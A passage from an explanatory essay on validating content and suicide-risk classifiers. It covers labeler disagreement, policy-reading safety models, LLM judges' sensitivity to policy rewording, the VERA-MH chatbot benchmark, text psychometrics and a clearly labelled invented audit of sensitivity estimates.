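Luo and colleagues had the students edit harmless posts into hateful ones to get more violations, and added easily recognized nonviolations to keep violations rare. GPT-4 scored 92.5 out of 100 when every post counted equally, but a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 91, because about 91% of the 2,204 posts in the enlarged dataset were nonviolations. When the three possible answers (yes, no and unclear) counted equally, GPT-4 scored 41.4.

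GPT-4 also gave wrong legal reasons for correct answers. Both GPT-4 and the students flagged a post that described women as objects to buy, but GPT-4 cited the section on advocating genocide. A company that checked only the yes-or-no answers would have missed this mistake.

These results are too old to show what current models can do, because Zufall and colleagues used a small BERT-family model and Luo and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-4. But people still disagree about what counts as hateful. In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen, 2026), trained students labeled thousands of English tweets, and their alpha for "hateful" was only 0.46. The codebook counted degrading someone over political differences as hateful. MLCommons explicitly accepts demeaning people for their political affiliation,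 so the same insult would get opposite labels under the two definitions.

Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, offer one explanation for why labelers disagree. They collected 98 definitions of hate speech from laws, research and platforms, interviewed researchers, and had experts sort the themes into eight facets. Labelers can see a message's content and language style, but they often have to infer the speaker, context, intention and impact. Giving them a written definition may not be enough to produce agreement. In an earlier experiment that Sang and Stanton cite, labelers who read Twitter's definition moved partly toward it, but their agreement, measured by alpha, was still 0.29.

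### Classifiers that read a policy when they are used

A newer kind of classifier takes the definition as an input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models that receive a written policy and content, then return a judgment and their reasoning. A traditional classifier learns only from labeled examples, so changing the policy requires retraining. Llama Guard was an early step toward the newer design. In some training examples, Meta deleted the violated category from the prompt and changed the label to "safe", which taught the model to apply only the categories it was given.

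A developer could make a working classifier by pasting the text of the EU offense into gpt-oss-safeguard, without labeling any training examples. Someone would still have to show that its flags correspond to the offense. The statute doesn't include the court decisions that explain "inciting" and "hatred", and the chat lacks the facts needed to judge publicity and intent. A strict reading would clear almost every private conversation because the offense requires public incitement. If the developer deletes "publicly" to avoid this, the policy no longer describes the offense.

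Classifiers with a changeable policy still depend on labels. OpenAI built the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding a model for matching human experts' judgments on other labeling tasks, but OpenAI doesn't say what kind of experts they were. *SingGuard* (2026), a newer classifier of this type, also learned from labeled data matched to policies. Label provenance for such a classifier therefore includes the judgments used in its general training, the exact policy text and the labels in whatever test the developer runs. The policy may also reuse definitions that were themselves borrowed. *CourtGuard* (2026), for example, tested the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model with the MLCommons definitions pasted in as its policy.

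OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the two models matched the reference labels on 46.3% and 43.6% of inputs, compared with 52.2% for OpenAI's internal tool. The test was demanding because a model had to be right about several policies at once. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 93% accuracy on each. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that the models' stated reasoning may not reflect the policy they were given. A developer therefore can't confirm that the model applied the statute just by reading its explanation.

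Results can also vary a lot between models that receive the same policy, as they did when Farinhas and colleagues gave both models MindGuard's categories.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested whether rewording a policy without changing its meaning changes the verdicts models reach under it. General-purpose models judged records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The researchers rewrote the policy, had three people confirm that each rewrite kept the meaning, and subtracted the verdict changes that occurred when they reran the same prompt.

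Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts and 6.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. For Gemini 3 Flash, rearranging the sentences had a larger effect, 10.4%. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always toward "safe", so the models were using the policy. But adding irrelevant text, such as version numbers and review notes, also changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts.

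Rewording changed the verdicts of GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest model tested, no more often than repeating an identical prompt, which gave inconsistent verdicts about 6% of the time. Of its changed verdicts, 31% were on clear cases under rewrites that kept the meaning, but run-to-run variation could explain these. Better models may therefore solve much of the wording problem.

Weng and colleagues didn't test gpt-oss-safeguard or policies with specialized legal terms. Their result about exceptions is still a reason for caution when pasting in a statute, because legislators often put exceptions in separate clauses. For example, truth is a defense to Canada's offense of willfully promoting hatred, but the defense appears in a separate subsection from the offense.

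### Company rules that are stricter than the law

A company can reply that it never meant to enforce the law. Ghosh and colleagues call their definitions a baseline and expect some providers to be stricter. As with extremist propaganda, this reply is a good one when the classifier only limits what a chatbot writes. For example, a company doesn't need proof of incitement to stop its chatbot from writing a demeaning poem about disabled people.

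A legal category name misleads people who treat a flag as a legal finding. If a company reported 10,000 cases of "defamation", readers might assume that users had made 10,000 unlawful statements, although nobody had checked whether the claims were false or whether anyone but the user had seen them. A tenant suspended for "defamation" after making a truthful complaint might believe the complaint was illegal. A company that sent every "hate" flag to the German police would probably be reporting mostly lawful speech. A name such as "damaging claim about a named person" would more accurately describe what the "defamation" classifier can detect.

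The name can also give false reassurance, because the category is narrower than defamation law in some countries. In England, a person sued for a defamatory statement generally has to prove that it was true. A classifier that followed Meta's wording exactly would let through an accusation that nobody can check, because it isn't "verifiably false", but a user who published it could still lose in court.

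## How to validate a borrowed definition for use in conversations

A company that borrows a clinical or legal definition needs new evidence that it is valid for conversations, because the existing evidence came from interviews, records and trials. The company also has to make several decisions before anyone labels a message, and a better model can't correct mistakes in those decisions.

One of the best-documented attempts is VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, from the American mental health company Spring Health. One language model plays users at different levels of suicide risk, the chatbot under test replies, and another model, the judge, grades the conversation. The paper *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the May 2026 version, and *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* compares an earlier version with clinicians' ratings.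 The judge grades chatbots, not users, but it is still a classifier that applies clinical ideas to text, so it needs the same kinds of evidence.

| Step | How far VERA-MH has got |
|---|---|
| 1. State the decision the score will serve | Done: comparing and improving chatbots |
| 2. List what the source definition needs and the text lacks | Partly: the rubric checks whether the chatbot asked about suicide |
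| 3. Rename the category if its meaning is now narrower | Done: "potential risk", with a warning about its use |
| 4. Fix the unit of analysis | Done: one whole conversation |
| 5. Record label provenance | Done: ratings and rubric versions are public |
| 6. Measure agreement among qualified labelers | Done, but within one company |
| 7. Test against related and unrelated constructs | Open |
| 8. Compare with a reference standard from outside the text | Open: the users are simulated |
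| 9. Check groups, languages and domains | Mostly open: the tested version had no users under 18 |
| 10. Study what the action does to people | Open |
| 11. Repeat after changes | Partly: the clinicians rated an earlier version |

### Decisions to make before labeling

Showing a helpline banner and alerting a teenager's parents need separate limits on errors, even if both rely on the same classifier. A company might accept 20 needless banners for every useful one, but only one needless alert for every three justified ones. It should write these limits down before it sees any results, while nobody has a reason to defend the model's performance.

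The purpose also determines which errors are serious. In VERA-MH, a chatbot that misses a sign of risk is graded "high potential for harm", while one that wrongly identifies risk is graded only "suboptimal". This ranking makes sense if a false alarm leads to an unnecessary question, but a false alarm could be the worse error if it leads to a call to an abusive parent.

The company then lists the facts the source definition requires. For the Columbia scale, these include whether the person intends to act and whether the thoughts are current. Labelers should record whether the user volunteered each fact, gave it when asked, or never gave it. They also need to be able to answer "unknown".

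How a classifier treats unknown facts can matter more than its rules. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) tested a filter for mental health chatbots' replies on 500 borderline prompts that most of a panel of safety classifiers had judged harmless. The filter assumed the worst about any fact it couldn't determine and blocked 80 replies. It would have blocked 24 if it had ignored unknown facts. Sending every conversation with an unknown fact to a human reviewer would have meant reviewing 431 of the 500.

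When conversations usually lack important facts, the category needs a narrower name, such as "expresses a wish to die", which describes a message, instead of "suicidal", which describes a person. Belli and colleagues warn against using VERA-MH's "Detects Potential Risk" dimension alone to measure how accurately a chatbot detects risk. A company that advertised its score on this dimension as "suicide detection accuracy" would be ignoring that warning.

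VERA-MH's judge evaluates each conversation independently and uses only its text, so it can't assess danger that builds up over several conversations or give credit for a banner or a call from a human reviewer. This works for comparing models but not for evaluating a whole product such as Ash, which combines a chatbot with a separate classifier.

Knowing how labels were assigned can show how much the labelers agreed. Lyu and colleagues had two clinicians, both doctoral trainees in clinical psychology, label 94 messages. They agreed fully on 41. For 52 others, more than half of the total, the team used the more experienced trainee's label, and the last one was settled in a meeting. Readers told only that "clinicians labeled 94 messages" might not realize how often the two disagreed and one person's label was used.

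### Why clinicians agreed in one study and not in others

In the VERA-MH study, six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions: potential risk, direct questions about suicide, guidance toward human help, a supportive style, and suitable limits on the AI's role. Three clinicians rated each conversation. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82), and all three gave the same grade 75% of the time.

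When two clinicians disagreed, their most common pair of grades was "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two extremes. This can happen because the most serious fault determines the whole grade. If one clinician accepts the crisis number in a reply and the other considers it invalid, they can give the reply opposite grades.

Psychiatrists agreed far less in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), in which three of them rated 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities. Their intraclass correlations, which measure agreement on numerical ratings and equal 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Agreement was worst on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different clinical priorities, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged.

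One explanation for the clinicians' agreement is that VERA-MH divides the judgment into narrow questions, most of them yes-or-no. Belli and colleagues report that this made ratings more consistent, as it did for laypeople who applied the EU's definition of incitement to hatred. But the VERA-MH clinicians also worked for the same company, trained together and got feedback after every 30 conversations. Outside clinicians would need to use the same form before anyone could say how much of the agreement comes from the questions.

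Someone needs to read the remaining disagreements as well as count them. A clearer codebook may help if labelers disagree about whether a user mentioned a method. But if they disagree about how directive a chatbot should be with a suicidal person, the company has to choose a policy and say whose view it adopted. Jafari and colleagues warn that averaging such ratings can produce a compromise that matches no psychiatrist's approach.

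### The model as judge and the simulated users

VERA-MH's judge agreed with the clinicians' majority grades about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. Agreement (alpha) was 0.81 with GPT-4o as the judge and between 0.77 and 0.82 across the four models tested. Majority grades are less erratic than individual ones, so they are easier to match. When the researchers counted GPT-4o as one more rater, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone.

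The judges were weaker at finding the worst behavior. Of the 106 grades that the clinicians' majority put at "high potential for harm", the best judge found 90 (85%) and the worst found 82 (77%). GPT-4o gave 25 grades that were more severe than the majority's and 25 that were more lenient. A developer who looked only at its average grade might therefore see little wrong with it, although it missed some dangerous replies.

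In 144 of 270 ratings, clinicians faulted the chatbot for never checking whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. They faulted it for overlooking signs of risk in only four, so the study provides much less evidence about whether the judge can recognize that failure.

A test made of clear examples can overstate how well a classifier performs. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, had a model judge rate how concerning chatbots' replies were. The judge almost perfectly separated conversations chosen as clearly high or low risk (AUROC 0.98), but its ratings of ordinary test exchanges correlated only 0.49 with those of individual clinicians. Two clinicians' ratings of the same exchange correlated 0.41, so the judge did no worse than a second clinician, but neither correlation justifies much confidence in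 a single rating.

Clinicians also rated the realism of VERA-MH's simulated users on a five-point scale. The median was 4 for how the users presented as people with mental health concerns and 3 for how they communicated. The raters' main complaint was repetition. Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated exchanges averaged 4.15 on a differently worded scale. Such ratings show that a transcript seems plausible to a clinician, but not that real users in crisis write that way.

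Each simulated user in VERA-MH has an assigned level of suicide risk and an assigned level of openness about it. Clinicians who read the conversations chose the assigned risk level 72% of the time, and when they didn't, they usually chose a lower one. Either the model played the part too mildly or the clinicians missed something, and there is no real person to interview to find out which. The clinicians chose the assigned level of openness only 37% of the time, so the test may not contain the intended mix of frank and guarded users.

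### Text psychometrics

A classifier can match human labels and still miss obvious expressions of the construct. Low and colleagues use the term "text psychometrics" for testing text-based measures as thoroughly as psychologists test questionnaires. Their main new tool is a content validity test set, a list of words and phrases that clinicians consider unmistakable signs of a construct. Researchers run the classifier on the list and count how many entries it detects.

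They tried this with classifiers for 13 issues, including suicide and eating problems, in conversations from Crisis Text Line, an American helpline. They computed AUROC against the counselors' own labels. The table gives averages across the issues.

| Method | AUROC | Obvious phrases detected |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to one typical phrase | 0.82 | 51% |
| Word counts from a general-purpose dictionary, trained on 4,000 conversations | 0.82 | 77% |
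| Gemma 7B, a small language model | 0.82 | 91% |
| Similarity to many typical phrases | 0.82 | 100% |

All four methods look equally good by AUROC, the usual measure, yet one missed half of the obvious phrases. A phrase such as "chew and spit", which refers to an eating disorder, may be so rare in the test conversations that missing it hardly affects the AUROC. The perfect score in the last row is expected, because that method uses the same list of phrases. GPT-4o detected 94% on average when Low and colleagues applied it to similar issues on Reddit.

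The list tests only for missed cases, so a company also needs a list of texts that resemble the construct without expressing it, such as a eulogy, a song lyric or "this homework is killing me". Low and colleagues also suggest reading a sample of errors, because some are more reasonable than others. For example, mistaking a post about a friend's suicide for one about the writer's own suicidal thoughts is easier to understand than flagging a post unrelated to mental health.

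Comparing scores with established measures can show whether a classifier detects a particular state or general distress. Low and colleagues cite a paranoia classifier whose scores rose with clinical ratings of paranoia and fell with measures of anxiety and depression. Closely related states are harder to separate. Plank, Zlomuzica and colleagues trained a model to estimate depression from people's descriptions of their symptoms (*From prediction to measurement*). Its scores correlated 0.69 with a depression questionnaire and 0.63 with an anxiety questionnaire. The difference was statistically significant, but a high score would be poor evidence that someone was depressed rather than anxious. The two questionnaires correlated 0.83 with each other, so some of the overlap comes from people being both depressed and anxious or from the questionnaires measuring similar things.

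Low and colleagues also describe a stronger test, in which researchers randomly assign people to a relaxing or stressful task and then ask them to write about how they feel. A valid anxiety score should be lower after the relaxing task. Inducing suicidal thoughts this way would be unethical, so for the most serious categories researchers have to observe people who already have such thoughts.

### A reference standard from outside the text

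For suicidal ideation, a good reference standard would be a Columbia interview soon after the conversation, with the user's consent. The interviewer shouldn't know the classifier's score. The company should invite both flagged and unflagged users with the same message, so that an invitation doesn't reveal that a person was flagged.

Many apparent reference standards come from the same text that the classifier reads. In a second study, Low and colleagues predicted which Crisis Text Line conversations would end with a request for emergency services. The test set contained 206 such conversations and 2,152 with people who had suicidal desire but no plan, means or time frame. The model did nearly as well with the first three quarters of the messages as with all of them, which could help a helpline alert a supervisor sooner. But the helpline's staff had based their decisions on the same conversations.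 The study also left out intermediate cases, such as people with a plan but no access to means. The results are therefore evidence that a model can anticipate the staff's decision in fairly distinct cases, but weaker evidence that it can predict who would have attempted suicide.

Plank and colleagues had a better reference for part of their work, because psychologists had interviewed and diagnosed 601 outpatients at a German clinic. With the better-performing methods, patients whose main diagnosis was a depressive disorder scored about half a standard deviation higher than the others. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen patient with that diagnosis would outscore a randomly chosen patient without it about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This difference may be useful for research on groups, but it is far too weak for decisions about individuals.

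### An invented audit of a million conversations

Suppose a company runs a suicide classifier on 1,000,000 conversations, and trained reviewers read random samples of what it flagged and what it didn't.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2,000 | 998,000 |
| Reviewed | 400 | 5,000 |
| True cases found | 160 | 2 |
| Estimated true cases in total | 800 | about 400 |

The positive predictive value is 160 / 400, or 40%. The estimate of sensitivity is less certain:

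sensitivity = 800 / (800 + 400) = 67%

The 67% sensitivity estimate depends on just two missed cases. The 95% confidence interval for two cases in a sample of 5,000 is about 0.005% to 0.14%, which corresponds to between 48 and 1,440 missed cases among the unflagged conversations. Sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 36% to 94%, even ignoring the smaller uncertainty about the flags. A company that reported "67% sensitivity" without this range would greatly overstate how precisely it knew the classifier's sensitivity.

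Missed cases are likely to be most common just below the threshold, so reviewers can look there first. Suppose 20,000 unflagged conversations scored in that range. The first sample would have included about 100 of them, and suppose both missed cases were among those 100. The company then reviews 2,000 more conversations from the same range and finds 40 more cases. The combined rate is 42 in 2,100, or 2%. This gives an estimated 400 missed cases near the threshold, with an uncertainty range of about 290 to 540.

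The rest of the unflagged group contains 978,000 conversations. The reviewers found no cases in the 4,900 they checked, but that result is compatible with as many as 740 missed cases in the whole group. Adding the two upper limits, which is cautious, gives a maximum of about 1,280, which leads to the third range in the table.

| Reviews of unflagged conversations | Range for sensitivity |
|---|---|
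| 5,000 at random | 36% to 94% |
| 7,000 at random, with three missed cases found | 39% to 90% |
| 5,000 at random and 2,000 near the threshold | 39% to 73% |
| The same, plus 15,100 from the rest with no missed cases found | 53% to 73% |

The 2,000 extra reviews narrow the range much more when drawn from near the threshold than when drawn at random. Almost all of the narrowing comes from lowering the upper end, because these reviews rule out the possibility that the classifier misses hardly anyone. Raising the lower end requires many more reviews of low-scoring conversations. At three minutes each, the 2,000 reviews would take 100 hours and the further 15,100 would take 755.

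Those low-scoring conversations matter because a classifier can give a real case a very low score. The conversation in which an Ash user described suicidal thoughts with colors and symbols might have scored close to zero. A second model of a different design could help reviewers find likely cases in this group with less effort, but they would still need a random sample to find the cases that both models missed.

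So far the audit has compared the classifier only with reviewers who read the same text. Suppose the company interviews 100 people whose flags the reviewers confirmed and 100 whose flags they dismissed. The interviewers find current suicidal ideation in 70 of the first group and 5 of the second. Among the 2,000 flags, the estimated number of true cases falls from 800 to 620 (70% of 800 plus 5% of 1,200), and the positive predictive value falls from 40% to 31%. These estimates assume one conversation per person and that the people who agreed to an interview resemble those who refused.

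### Groups, languages and domains

A classifier trained in one setting may learn patterns that are useful only there. Plank and colleagues propose testing for domain generality, the ability of a model trained on one kind of text to work on another. They used symptom descriptions that 500 people wrote for researchers, posts by 80 Reddit users, and the outpatients' answers to the clinic's written questions. The table gives the correlation between the language-based score and a depression questionnaire for models trained with one standard method.

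| Trained on | Symptom descriptions | Reddit posts | Clinic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom descriptions | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Reddit posts | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Clinic answers | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Nothing: similarity to questionnaire items | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

The model trained on symptom descriptions transferred best. It even did better on Reddit data than the model trained on that data, which had only 80 people to learn from. Plank and colleagues also found that when they used a second training method, what the model learned from the symptom descriptions resembled the content of a depression questionnaire. This suggests it had learned something about depression itself and not just about the setting.

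The paper describes its results as strong, but a correlation of 0.19 on the clinic's answers is weak and explains under 4% of the variation in questionnaire scores. People may express depression differently when they explain their problems to a clinic, or the model may have relied on clues specific to the symptom descriptions. The clinic was also in Germany, so the test changed the language along with the setting. Even good transfer wouldn't prove that the model measures depression, because if women scored higher on depression in all three settings, a model that partly detected gender would transfer well too.

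For a chatbot company, the most important transfer is from the labeled data to its own conversations. Ernala and colleagues' finding about proxy labels for schizophrenia suggests that the loss of accuracy can be large. The company should also compare error rates between age groups, dialects and languages, which takes more cases than an overall estimate. The first stage of the invented audit found two missed cases, too few to show whether the classifier misses boys more often than girls. With 42, the company could at least detect a very large difference.

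A rule can also fail because it depends on local details. The filter by Lyu and colleagues detects crisis resources by searching for 988 or 911, the American crisis and emergency numbers. A reply that gave a British user the number for the Samaritans helpline would count as giving no resource.

### What the action does to people

Even a perfect score wouldn't tell a company whether its response helps. A net benefit analysis, which Low and colleagues recommend, weighs correct flags against false ones according to what happens next. In a simple version, w is the harm of a false flag as a fraction of the benefit of a correct one:

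net benefit = correct flags − w × false flags

In the invented audit, an estimated 800 flags were correct and 1,200 were false. If a needless banner does one hundredth as much harm as a useful banner does good, the net benefit is equal to that of 788 useful banners. If a needless call to a parent does as much harm as a justified call does good, the net harm is equal to that of 400 needless calls. The same classifier would therefore be worth using to show banners but harmful if used to call parents.

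Estimating w requires data on what happens to people. A company could randomly assign flagged users to one of two responses that clinicians consider acceptable, such as an immediate banner or a direct question followed by a banner. It could then ask those who consent whether they contacted anyone and how they felt about the response. It should also check whether people disclose less once they know a disclosure can lead to an alert. If they do, flags could fall while the number of people at risk stays the same.

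### Checkable rules and the effects of a revision

Lyu and colleagues' filter is an attempt to make clinicians' decisions easy to inspect. The two trainees settled four checks for a chatbot's reply:

- If the user is in crisis or the conversation involves self-harm, the reply must include a crisis resource.
- If the user's condition is at least moderately severe, the reply must recommend a licensed professional.
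- The reply must not give a dose or instructions for taking a medication it names.
- If the conversation involves self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not affirm the behavior or give a numerical target.

A language model answers 16 factual questions about the conversation, such as whether it involves self-harm. For one question, whether the reply contains 988 or 911, a text search replaces the model's answer. Fixed rules then turn the answers into a verdict, and anyone can see which answer triggered which rule. A program that checks logical statements also proved that the rules had certain properties, for example that disordered eating alone would not count as self-harm.

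The researchers compared this filter with the same language model acting as a judge, which read the same rules and gave its verdict directly. The two reached the same outcome in only 104 of 294 conversations (35%). The judge's verdicts called for a crisis resource in 55 of the 65 replies that already contained one. When the researchers asked the same model a factual question about those 55 replies, it correctly identified a resource in 54. This error would have been hard to find from the judge's verdicts alone.

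The filter was easy to inspect but no more accurate than the judge. It wrongly required a crisis resource for 48% of the messages that the trainees said needed none, compared with 28% for the judge. Both missed two of the 13 cases in which a resource was required but absent. The proof covers only the rules, and the language model can still get the facts wrong.

Testing has to continue after a revision. In one revision, the trainees clarified that self-harm without suicidal intent should trigger the first check, and the team reworded the factual questions. On the trainees' labeled messages, the specificity of the filter's crisis signal rose from 28% to 61%, while its sensitivity fell from 94% to 83%. But on the 500 borderline prompts, the share of blocked replies rose from 6% to 16%, so a company that had repeated only the first test might have concluded that false alarms were falling.

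Because the filter records its facts, the researchers could find the cause of the increase. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed only one of the 500 outcomes. Most of the increase came from the reworded questions. In 56 conversations, the model couldn't answer one of them, and the filter treated each of these conversations as a crisis. Lyu and colleagues say the filter isn't ready for users, partly because only 56 of the 500 replies passed through unchanged.

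The same caution applies to VERA-MH, whose simulated users increased from 10 to 100 after the agreement study. Belli and colleagues cite the earlier agreement figures in support of the new version. Those figures are relevant because the rubric has the same five dimensions, but clinicians should also rate a sample from the new version. A company that changes its chatbot model, codebook, threshold or action would likewise have reason to repeat the steps that the change affects.

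### Weak interviews, high costs and urgent harm

An interview is a reasonable reference standard for whether someone has suicidal thoughts now, because the interviewer can ask the only person who knows. The case for using one is much weaker when an action depends on what someone will do. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions of suicide were only slightly better than chance. A company that calls the police because it expects an attack needs evidence about later events, and an interview can supply only part of it.

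Interviews are also imperfect measures of a person's current condition. In the DSM-5 field trials, kappa between clinicians ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis. A user may also tell a chatbot something they hide from an interviewer. When the interview and the classifier disagree, a researcher should look into why before counting the disagreement as the classifier's error.

Cost and privacy are harder to deal with. Shani and Stade acknowledge that clinical interviews with large samples are often unaffordable and propose an "n+1" approach, in which researchers improve measurement one step at a time. Interviewing even a small group can show how well a cheaper label works. Clinics that already record diagnostic interviews could, with patients' consent, supply both language and diagnoses. They could share linguistic features instead of the words themselves to reduce the risk of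 identifying anyone, but this wouldn't help a company that needs to test a classifier on full conversations.

Interviewing people about suicide also creates duties toward them, including having a plan for anyone who turns out to be in danger. A company that can't conduct these interviews can still have its chatbot ask users directly about suicide and compare their answers with the classifier's scores. The answers would still be text, and some would be false, but they would give labelers some of the facts they otherwise have to guess.

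The last objection is that people may die while a company collects evidence. This is a good reason to show a helpline number early, since a needless banner does little harm and the conversations that follow can help test the classifier. Low and colleagues make a similar point about follow-up after medical visits, where even a low-precision classifier might do more good than none. The argument is much weaker for alerting parents or the police, because a mistake can put someone in danger or in custody. A company that believes such alerts are too urgent to delay could begin with cases where the user has stated a current intention, have a trained person ask questions where possible, and record the outcome of every alert from the first day.
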